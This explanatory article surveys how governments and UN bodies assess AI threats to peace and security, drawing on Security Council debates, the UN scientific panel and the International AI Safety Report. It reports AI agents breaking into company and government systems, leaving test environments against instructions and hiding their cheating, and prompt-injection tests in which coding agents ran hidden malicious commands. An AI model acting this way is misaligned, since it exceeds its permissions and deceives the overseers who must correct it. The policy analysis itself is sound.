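# International Assessment of AI Threats to Peace and Security

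## What an international assessment of AI threats is

An international assessment of AI threats is a judgement that several governments make or commission about who or what could cause serious harm with artificial intelligence, how they could cause it, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It becomes a shared assessment when governments accept it as a common factual basis, whatever policies they then adopt. Governments already have arrangements of this kind for climate change, epidemics and famine, but nothing as settled for AI. The existing arrangements for AI are a UN panel of scientists, a review of research that grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, several national institutes that test AI models, and the intelligence services, which mostly keep their conclusions to themselves.

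The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, which learn from large amounts of data and can then perform a wide range of tasks, from translation to writing software. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the Bletchley review and usually known as the Safety Report, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that pays for compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which specialists measure in operations or chips. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. It may create files, use websites or hand work to other agents. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download,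 run and modify it, and its developer cannot withdraw it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill.

### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

In speeches these four words often stand in for one another. In an assessment each of them calls for different evidence.

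A hazard is anything that could cause harm. The UN General Assembly's 2016 definition, reproduced in the textbook table *Definitions of Hazard, Vulnerability, and Risk Definitions*, covers natural processes as well as human activity, and damage to property, economies and the environment as well as injury and death. A vulnerability is whatever makes people or systems easier to harm, though definitions differ slightly. Bengio and colleagues use the word as computer security specialists do, to mean a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit. The General Assembly's definition comes from disaster planning and includes physical, social and economic conditions, so a country with hardly any security engineers is vulnerable even if nobody has found a particular flaw.

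In ordinary security work, a threat is a person, group or state that could do deliberate harm. Analysts usually judge it by capability, intent and opportunity. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. UNDSS, the UN's department of safety and security, describes its system for protecting UN staff as "risk-based, not threat-based". Its officers assess threats but base their decisions on risk. For example, a dangerous armed group a thousand kilometres from any UN office may justify fewer guards than a minor one nearby.

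Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from an electricity company by blacking out a city. The hazard is an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in software. The vulnerability is a control computer the company has failed to update. Whether the gang is a threat depends on whether it could use the best model it can get to write an attack that works on such a computer (capability), whether it means to carry out the attack (intent), and whether it can reach the company's computer from outside (opportunity).

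An invented example shows how these combine. One government's analysts put the chance that the gang makes an attempt this year at 20%, the chance that an attempt reaches the machine at 10%, and the chance that the attack then works at 50%. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or a 1% chance of a blackout. The risk depends on both that chance and the harm a blackout would do to the city. If a second government, with different informants, puts the chance of an attempt at 80% and accepts the other two figures, it gets a 4% chance of a blackout. The two estimates differ fourfold even though the governments fully agree about what the AI model can do.

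The risk falls if the company updates its computer, even though the model is just as capable. If a developer releases an equally skilled open-weight model, every such gang becomes more capable at once.

The scheme fits less well when no human intends harm. Bengio and colleagues list malfunctions beside malicious use, and their malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. In such cases, researchers study a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, whereas an intelligence analyst would study intent. According to FICSA's *Role of UNSMS in Occupational Safety and Health*, a guide from a federation of UN staff associations, "security" in UN practice concerns events that people cause deliberately, and "safety" concerns the rest, such as natural disasters. An AI agent that breaks into a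 network nobody told it to enter fits neither category well. An assessment of AI threats therefore has to cover both the people and the AI systems that could cause harm.

### The steps of an assessment

Any assessment starts by choosing which risks to cover. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks, has grown to 1,600 entries, too many for one body to assess. The 2026 Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Setting the scope requires little secret information, but it is the first step at which states pursue their own interests. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over whether a weapon counts as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets, or only if it also identifies them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer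 and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces this seemingly technical dispute to states' interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

Gathering evidence comes next, and access to it is very uneven. Developers hold most of the information. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests, and the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. They have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping the model secure. Academics can read what developers publish and examine open-weight models directly, but they cannot afford to repeat a frontier training run. AI security institutes, which some countries call safety institutes or standards centres,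 are government bodies that test advanced models. They can see more than academics if a developer gives them access. Intelligence services have evidence the others lack about what hostile states or groups intend, but they seldom publish it because doing so can expose the source.

Geography adds to the imbalance because most governments have to assess technology whose developers are subject to another country's laws. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

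The UN has tried several ways of dividing this labour in other fields. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University sorts them into four in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*:

| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Existing example | Main weakness or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | Climate panel (IPCC) | Can miss national circumstances |
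| UN | UN, country by country | Famine monitoring | Costly, and needs many agencies to cooperate |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN combines the results | Epidemic and nuclear safety reporting | Uneven quality, late or missing reports |
| UN | National bodies | World Bank climate data portal | May supply data without any evaluation of risk |

Fournier-Tombs expects the UN's AI panel to begin with the first arrangement. The third is cheaper for the UN and draws on local knowledge, but the obvious problem with using it for AI is that the two countries with the most to report would be reporting on their own companies.

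The third step is to judge likelihood and severity. For common harms such as fraud, analysts can try to count cases. The gravest harms have never happened, so analysts rely on structured opinion instead. In the Delphi method, for instance, a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires to try to reach a consensus. Test results also help, though they rarely yield a probability. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A cautious government can reasonably read "could not rule out" as a warning, and a sceptical one can read it as an admission that the tests proved nothing. Even when tests find no problem, the model may not be safe, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, testers with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws.

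The next step is to agree on a text. For the Safety Report, a team of more than 30 people writes the drafts. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups comment on a consolidated version. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. No government can delete a sentence, which protects the science, but no government has to endorse one either. The organisers of the Singapore Consensus sent their draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds, looking for points of broad agreement. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei contributed in an individual capacity, so people from rival companies can evidently agree on common wording. Getting their governments to agree would be a greater achievement. The information that matters at this stage is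 how far each government will compromise, and diplomats are the ones who have it.

The last step is updating the assessment. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Their report appeared in February 2026, and by July Casper and Mindermann were describing a marked jump in cyber capabilities with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Frequent revision can make it harder to compare results over time. Fournier-Tombs argues in the Global Observatory article that policymakers can only tell whether a policy works if they can compare risk from one year to the next, which requires the same measures each year. But most models soon score near the maximum on an AI test, and it no longer tells them apart. Researchers then have to replace the test, so new results can't be compared directly with earlier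 ones. Here too, developers have the newest information because they see a model before anyone outside does.

### Assessment and regulation

An assessment states what could happen and how likely it is, while regulation sets out what people may or must do about it. In the blackout example, two governments could agree on the one per cent estimate, yet one might restrict the model while the other accepts the risk because the model is useful. Bengio and colleagues therefore make no policy recommendations, and note that acceptable levels of risk may differ between regions. Casper and Mindermann likewise call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

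In practice, thresholds make the two harder to keep apart. A risk threshold is a limit that triggers a specific action once a risk exceeds it. In famine monitoring, for example, intervention can follow after a country passes a certain level on a five-point scale. Thresholds are attractive for AI, and Casper and Mindermann think that even competing companies and governments may find it in their interest to cooperate on them. But when a finding triggers an action, a state that accepts the finding has largely accepted the action. A government that dislikes the action therefore has a strong reason to contest the evidence, and it may do so in scientific language.

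### UN bodies and the line between civilian and military AI

The Security Council has fifteen members, including five permanent members that can veto its decisions. It can impose obligations on every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and an open debate in September 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that the debate did not aim at any decision. The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote. Its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, but it can pass them without consensus and can set up new bodies. A scientific panel is a group of experts who review evidence for governments but have no governing power. In August 2025, the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI.

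That last restriction reflects how the UN generally divides its work on AI. The panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deal with non-military uses, while military uses go through disarmament channels. A group of government experts in Geneva discusses autonomous weapons, and a separate General Assembly resolution of December 2025 called for three days of informal exchanges on other military uses, scheduled for June 2026.

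The line between civilian and military AI depends on how a system is used, so the same model can fall on either side. If a gang uses a commercial model to attack a power grid, that is a civilian matter, even though the result may endanger international peace, which is why Bruun and colleagues treat such dangers under civilian AI. If an army uses the same model to plan strikes, that is a military matter and outside the panel's remit. The division has advantages, since armed forces would be unlikely to open their systems to a panel of 40 scientists, and a fight over weapons could stall work on everything else. But it also means that neither track can assess everything one model makes possible. The European Union has traditionally kept the two apart as well, but in October 2025 it made defence one of 11 priority sectors in its strategy for AI adoption.

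### Kinds of evidence

Governments that want to judge AI threats can draw on expert reviews of published research, tests of models by government institutes, incident reports, monitoring of chips and data centres, crisis simulations, risk models that combine several sources, and the record of earlier assessments between rival states. Each can be judged by what it can show and whether a rival government would believe it, and few sources do well on both. An intercepted message may leave the intelligence service that holds it in no doubt about a group's intentions, yet fail to persuade a government that cannot see it. Anyone can check a review of published papers, but such a review leaves out most of what the developers know.

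## The threats to peace and security that international bodies have named

A foreign minister's warning to the Security Council that AI could start a war is good evidence of what her government fears, or wants others to fear, but poor evidence of how likely the war is. Speakers rarely attach a probability to a threat or say how they know about it. Some also have something to gain, such as a company chief whose warning that his product is dangerous implies that it is powerful. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel acknowledged that many people take such warnings for a marketing stunt. He replied that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour behind the warnings.

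Members of the Security Council speak for their own governments and invited experts speak for themselves, so the Council has not named a threat just because one of them has. Joint texts are harder to get. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* recounts that on 31 December 2025 four of the fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a statement acknowledging significant risks from irresponsible uses of AI. In September 2026 the members negotiated a statement on terrorism that needed the consent of all fifteen, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over the statement's language on new technology.

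Most of the lists of threats come from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who leaves office at the end of December 2026. He spoke at four of the five main debates on the subject, so some of the agreement between them comes from him repeating the same points.

### Five debates in the Security Council

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, told members that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, had shocked and impressed him. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, lists his warnings about cyberattacks on infrastructure and peacekeeping operations, disinformation and hate speech, malfunctioning AI systems, and the interaction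 between AI and nuclear weapons or biotechnology. Jack Clark, a guest speaker and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of the systems' "chaotic or unpredictable behavior", as quoted by Lederer (2023) in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*. Another guest, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI would carry a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

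Almost everything that later speakers feared came up at the first meeting, though some of it only briefly. The follow-up was mostly about people misusing AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), a research group's guide to the Council's work. At an October 2024 meeting on scientific advances, one speaker did raise artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The verbatim record, the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), shows that the speaker cited it alongside quantum technology as an example of where science was heading.

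The United States chaired the second formal debate on AI on 19 December 2024. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, Guterres calls recent wars testing grounds for military AI and fears for human control over weapons. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, addressed the danger of AI itself, telling members there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks.

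South Korea's Security Council debate of 24 September 2025 introduced a second sense of "control". Guterres again asked for human control over the use of force, while Bengio, speaking by video, listed the loss of human control over AI systems alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and concentrated power. The American delegate dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress, according to the UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General, at Security Council*.

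A year later France devoted a Security Council meeting to loss of control. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report as saying that the session, held on 23 September 2026, was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was the calmest of the executives. He thought the greatest risk was unequal access to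 powerful AI, and he complained that science-fiction imagery frightens the public needlessly, according to the Arabic newspaper report *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (Asharq Al-Awsat).

On 24 November 2026, at a debate on conflict resolution that Latvia convened, Guterres named three principal risks: military use of AI, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commerce and geopolitical rivalry. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported the speech at length. He did not include loss of control over AI systems, probably because of the debate's theme rather than a change of mind. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he had cited developers' warnings of existential risk the day before, at an AI safety summit in Barbados.

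The Council's presidency rotates monthly and the presiding state chooses such themes, so the September meeting mainly reflects what France thought urgent. But the argument had also changed since 2023, when Clark and Zeng could only say that such systems might misbehave. In 2026 Bengio could point to agents that had done so outside the laboratory.

### How each threat could endanger peace

Military AI endangers peace mainly by speeding up decisions. Suppose an army's software sifts drone footage and proposes targets faster than officers can check them. Some of the targets are wrong, and one strike hits a site the enemy considers vital. The enemy's software recommends a response within minutes, before anyone has asked whether the strike was a mistake. Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, said at a debate in September 2025 that AI makes it politically and practically easier to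 use force and leaves less time for diplomacy. At the same debate, Britain's David Lammy spoke of miscalculation and unintended escalation, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported. Civilians can suffer even without escalation. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned in November 2026 that systems advising commanders could produce unlawful targeting decisions on a large scale, according to *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي وحظر الروبوتات القاتلة*, a report by the Syrian news agency SANA.

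Guterres warned about AI and nuclear weapons in all four of his speeches. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* that in November 2026 he called building AI into nuclear command a recipe for disaster. Nuclear command is the chain of people and machines through which a state would order a launch. The usual fear is that a warning system misreads harmless data as incoming missiles, and that a leader with a few minutes to decide trusts the machine. Guterres demands that a human keep the final decision, but this only partly helps, because the human may know only what the software shows on the screen.

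A cyberattack becomes a matter for the Security Council when one state blames another for it. The attacker may be a gang with a capable model, like the one in the blackout example. Guterres said in September 2025 that such attacks could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in minutes, according to IANS's *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI over use*. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in 2024 that they can be hard to trace. So the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. Bruun and colleagues, in the SIPRI yearbook, class this as a danger of civilian AI, though it can put two governments in a crisis that neither army started.

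Biological misuse could similarly turn a civilian tool into the cause of an international emergency. Clark told the Council in 2023 that a system that helps people understand biology can also help them build biological weapons. Amodei returned to bioterrorism in 2026. The model would supply knowledge that a small group lacks, but the group would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent, and it could fail at any of these steps. If it succeeded with a contagious agent, the outbreak would cross borders. A chemical attack would involve the same steps, but a chemical does not spread from person to person.

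Guterres said in November 2026 that a fabricated voice or video can derail a peace process or incite violence. For example, a fake recording of a negotiator ordering an ambush could surface during ceasefire talks. If she needed two days to prove it was fake, fighters on the other side might already have taken revenge and their delegation gone home. Guterres added that disinformation attacks are often misogynistic and aim to silence women politicians and peacemakers. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported that India's ambassador described a less visible form of the threat at the same debate, in which manipulated or inaccurate data misleads the officials who rely on it.

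Loss of control can threaten peace on a small scale when an agent completes a developer's task in a way nobody intended and enters a foreign government's network. Australia's prime minister said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia is a US ally, but a rival government that found an American company's agent in its files might well assume that Washington had sent it. On a larger scale, a European diplomat asked before the September meeting whether algorithms that interact with each other could one day trigger a war, as The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond* reported.

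On the larger scale, which Altman and Amodei had in mind, AI systems become so capable that people can no longer stop or correct them at all. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has said he shares the industry's concern about an existential risk, according to GDN Online. For this to happen, the systems would also have to keep pursuing aims that people do not want, resist attempts to shut them down, and gain enough resources to succeed.

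The race that Guterres describes is dangerous largely because it makes the other threats worse. A company that fears its competitor will release first has a reason to cut its testing short, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to allow this. The companies say they cannot slow down alone, but Bengio disputes this and told the Council that the race results from the companies' own choices. If he is right, this threat is easier to remove than the others, because nobody has to solve a technical problem first.

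In 2025 Bengio said that AI could enable a disproportionate concentration of economic, political or military power. At the Barbados summit Guterres said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that two countries and a few companies held most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments without that capacity have to trust those that have it. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Russia's delegate said that the gap between rich and poor countries could lead to social tension and new conflicts.

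Guterres treats the strain on resources as part of the race. Data centres need electricity, water and chips made with scarce minerals, so a town may compete with a data centre for water while governments compete for mines. This is probably the longest path to conflict, and governments have many chances to settle disputes before anyone fights.

### What the lists share

Guterres, the UN Panel and SIPRI differ in scope. Guterres can name any threat. The Panel's non-military mandate rules out autonomous weapons and nuclear command, however dangerous its members think they are. Bruun and colleagues at SIPRI cover military and civilian AI together.

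All three accounts include some form of misuse of widely available AI. In November 2026 Guterres warned that armed groups as well as states were gaining access to autonomous military capabilities. Bengio listed catastrophic misuse by terrorists first among the threats in his September speech, and SIPRI includes malicious uses of civilian models. Guterres and Bengio also name concentrated power as a threat. Bengio was speaking for himself, however, not on behalf of the Panel's 40 members.

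The Panel stands out for its attention to loss of control. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reported that the Panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control just before the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. The Panel reportedly concluded that the attack on Hugging Face gave no assurance that humans can reliably keep such systems under control. This means that nobody has shown the systems to be controllable, which is a weaker claim than a prediction that people will lose control of them.

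Strain on energy, water and minerals is the most distinctive item on Guterres's list, and neither Bengio nor the company chiefs named it as a main threat in September 2026. *Aware but Unwired*, a study of the Council and AI from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, also names the use of AI to evade sanctions. None of Guterres's three headings mentions this threat, although the Council imposes sanctions and has an interest in whether they work.

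### Events, experiments and reasoning

For most of the threats, events or tests support the early steps of the path, and reasoning alone supports the last one.

| Threat | What events or tests support | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Reports that armies have used algorithms to select targets | Faster decisions turn a clash into a wider war |
| Nuclear command | No publicly known accident that AI caused | A false alarm leads to a launch |
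| Cyberattack | AI agents broke into real company and government systems | An attack on infrastructure sets states against each other |
| Biological misuse | Tests that could not rule out help for novices | A group completes a weapon and releases it |
| Disinformation | Convincing fake voices and videos | A fake ends a peace process |
| Loss of control | Agents left their test environments against instructions | People can no longer stop or correct AI systems |
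| Race | Open competition between companies and between states | Haste leads to a disaster |
| Concentration and resources | Counts of who builds models and who owns data centres | Inequality or scarcity leads to violence |

Some of the evidence that speakers offered does not fully support their claims. Asif told the Council that, in the fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles against another for the first time. He was speaking for one of the two sides, and the use of a fast missile is not in itself evidence about AI. Poland's president cited more than 100,000 confirmed incidents in his country in 2024 when he described attacks from hostile states, but readers cannot tell from that total how many involved AI. Guterres said in 2023 that AI-enabled attacks were already targeting infrastructure, which may well be correct,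 but other governments cannot check this without named cases.

Even a single event involving autonomous weapons can be hard to establish. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, had chosen its own target in August 2026 and killed three Ukrainians. Yet in the same week President Zelenskyy, whose country had the most reason to publicise the case, described AI deciding what happens on the battlefield as a point the war had not yet reached. Toyama and Zelenskyy may have meant different things, since one drone choosing a target is very different from AI directing a battle. Investigators would need the drone's software or records to settle what it did, and Russia is unlikely to hand them over.

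The events of 2026 bear most directly on loss of control. LeCun told the Council in December 2024 that there was no evidence of existential risk. Later events don't prove him wrong about the AI of that time, but governments can no longer take much comfort from his statement, because newer agents entered real systems against their developers' wishes. Bengio said the agents also altered their answers to hide their cheating. These incidents are strong evidence that developers cannot always contain their systems, but much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control for good, because the companies found out and responded.

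The lack of a known accident in nuclear command is only slightly reassuring. The few governments that would know about a near miss have strong reasons to keep it secret, so an outside body that tried to count such cases would probably find none even if some had happened.

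## Expert reviews of published research

A review panel reads research published by others, judges how reliable it is and summarizes it for governments. This is an inexpensive way to assess AI threats, and rival states can accept it fairly easily because nobody has to give outsiders access to laboratories or intelligence files. The two international reviews that cover AI are the Safety Report and the UN Panel's review.

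In 2023, Guterres set up an advisory body that later recommended a standing scientific panel at the UN. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, August 2024) examines how such a panel and the Safety Report could fit together. It proposes keeping both, with the UN leading a broad assessment and independent scientists continuing to write a narrower one about the most advanced AI.

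Something close to this has happened. The General Assembly gave its Panel a broad remit, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 Safety Report partly to complement the Panel's work. It is hard to say how much the Carnegie paper influenced these decisions.

### How the UN Panel works

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states committed to creating a panel. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over its terms, which Global Observatory describes as arduous, and the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Panel synthesises existing research and does none of its own. Each year it must present the Global Dialogue with a summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It may also issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on a single subject, whenever it thinks them necessary.

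Guterres recommended 40 candidates and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. They come from 37 countries and serve for three years. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia, Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan have one each. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. This promise is hard to check, and a scientist whose laboratory depends on state money may know what the state wants without being told.

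The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, between its members' first meeting in March 2026 and publication on 1 July. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

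The Panel says its text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This stops a single member from blocking a paragraph. But readers can't tell whether 39 members supported a sentence or only 25, and a government that dislikes a finding can suggest that its own national was among the doubters.

Governments do not vote on the text of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI Panel's process avoids a negotiation that could remove awkward findings, but it also means that no government has committed itself to any of them.

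The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced in July that its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. In July the Panel's members were planning briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. But their first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September and dealt instead with the attack on Hugging Face.

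### How the Safety Report is made

Governments appoint the members of the UN Panel, who then write without government involvement. Governments do not appoint the Safety Report's writers, but their nominees form an advisory panel that gives only technical feedback on the draft. The 2026 edition lists China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine among the nominating countries, but not the United States, which has the most leading AI developers. Americans still took part as writers and advisers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers.

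Bengio and colleagues' count of over 100 experts includes both the advisers and the 30 or so people who wrote the text. The experts hold different views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI may escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology and that talk of superintelligence misleads policymakers. The writers, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and he has ultimate responsibility for it as chair. However, a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported the work.

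Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works, run the secretariat. A government that distrusts Britain or finds Bengio too pessimistic could object to this arrangement even if the secretariat never edited the text.

Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, and the report appeared on 3 February 2026. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and cite 1,451 references.

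### What they found on security threats

The two reviews agree on the main security threats, though they word them differently and the Panel had five more months of evidence.

| Threat | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more | New models find flaws that people missed for decades; much depends on how fast defenders adopt AI |
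| Biological misuse | Developers could not rule out help for novices | Less expertise is needed than before; size of the risk poorly understood |
| Manipulation | Documented but not yet widespread | Documented; effect on particular elections disputed |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking |

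The extra months made the most difference to the evidence on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By July, the Panel could describe what newer models had done in a few weeks of testing. One model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets. Firefox's developers, who used such models to look for weaknesses, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

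The Firefox figure is alarming because attackers could have used every one of those bugs, and reassuring because all of them are now fixed. At a power company that updates its software once every few years, bugs like these stay open to attackers until the next update.

The Panel also considers attacks on AI agents. In tests, attackers hid instructions in documents or code that a programming agent would read, and the agent ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. That maximum doesn't describe the average agent, but an organisation that gives agents access to its systems clearly also gives attackers a new way to reach them.

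The reviews' assessment of loss of control seems to have changed considerably in seven months. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September, Bengio, speaking as the Panel's co-chair, said that "all three" conditions researchers had warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. Part of the change comes from a difference in definitions. The Safety Report defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The attack on Hugging Face would not count, because OpenAI stopped its agents. The Panel's September brief defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The attack comes much closer to meeting this definition, since the agents got out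 before anyone stopped them. Both texts can be right, but a diplomat who reads only the headlines may conclude that the experts changed their minds.

The Panel discusses concentrated power at greater length than the Safety Report does. It estimates that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, and warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. The Safety Report's summary of risks has no heading for concentrated power because Bengio and colleagues chose a narrower scope.

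Where the reviews agree, they should not count as two independent confirmations. A sceptical government could fairly object that the groups of experts behind them overlap. Bengio leads one review and co-leads the other, and two more members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its statements about security.

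### How they word uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues describe the type of evidence behind each risk. They consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity robust, and say that the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They give four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, rather than a single prediction. The OECD developed these scenarios for them.

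The Panel lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and the misuse of biology by non-state groups. Cyberattacks and loss of control are not on the list, though the Panel gives it only as examples. On control, the Panel says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. This is true, but it would still be true if agents violated them once in a billion tasks. Drug regulators cannot guarantee that a medicine is harmless either, but they can report how many of the 10,000 patients in a trial had a serious reaction, and the Panel has no comparable rate for AI agents.

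The AI Panel also does not define its probability terms, whereas the climate panel uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. When the AI Panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", one finance ministry can budget for a 1% chance and another for a 30% chance.

The report sometimes makes a claim more strongly in one place than in another. In one passage the Panel refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, but in a case study 15 pages later it acknowledges that some experts link recent elections to AI interference and others dispute the link. The case study is more reliable, because the 82 deepfakes it cites, of public figures in 38 countries over one year, show that fakes are common but not that they changed an election result.

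The co-chairs also speak more freely than they did in the report they signed. In the UN's announcement, Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species "are too high". UN News' *'The science is here'* placed her remark beside the report's findings on risk, so a reader could easily mistake it for one of them. The report does not make that judgement, and could hardly do so without breaking its mandate, because it is for governments to decide how much risk is too much.

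### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" is central to both reviews. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act before the evidence exists. If they wait for the evidence, harm may occur before they act.

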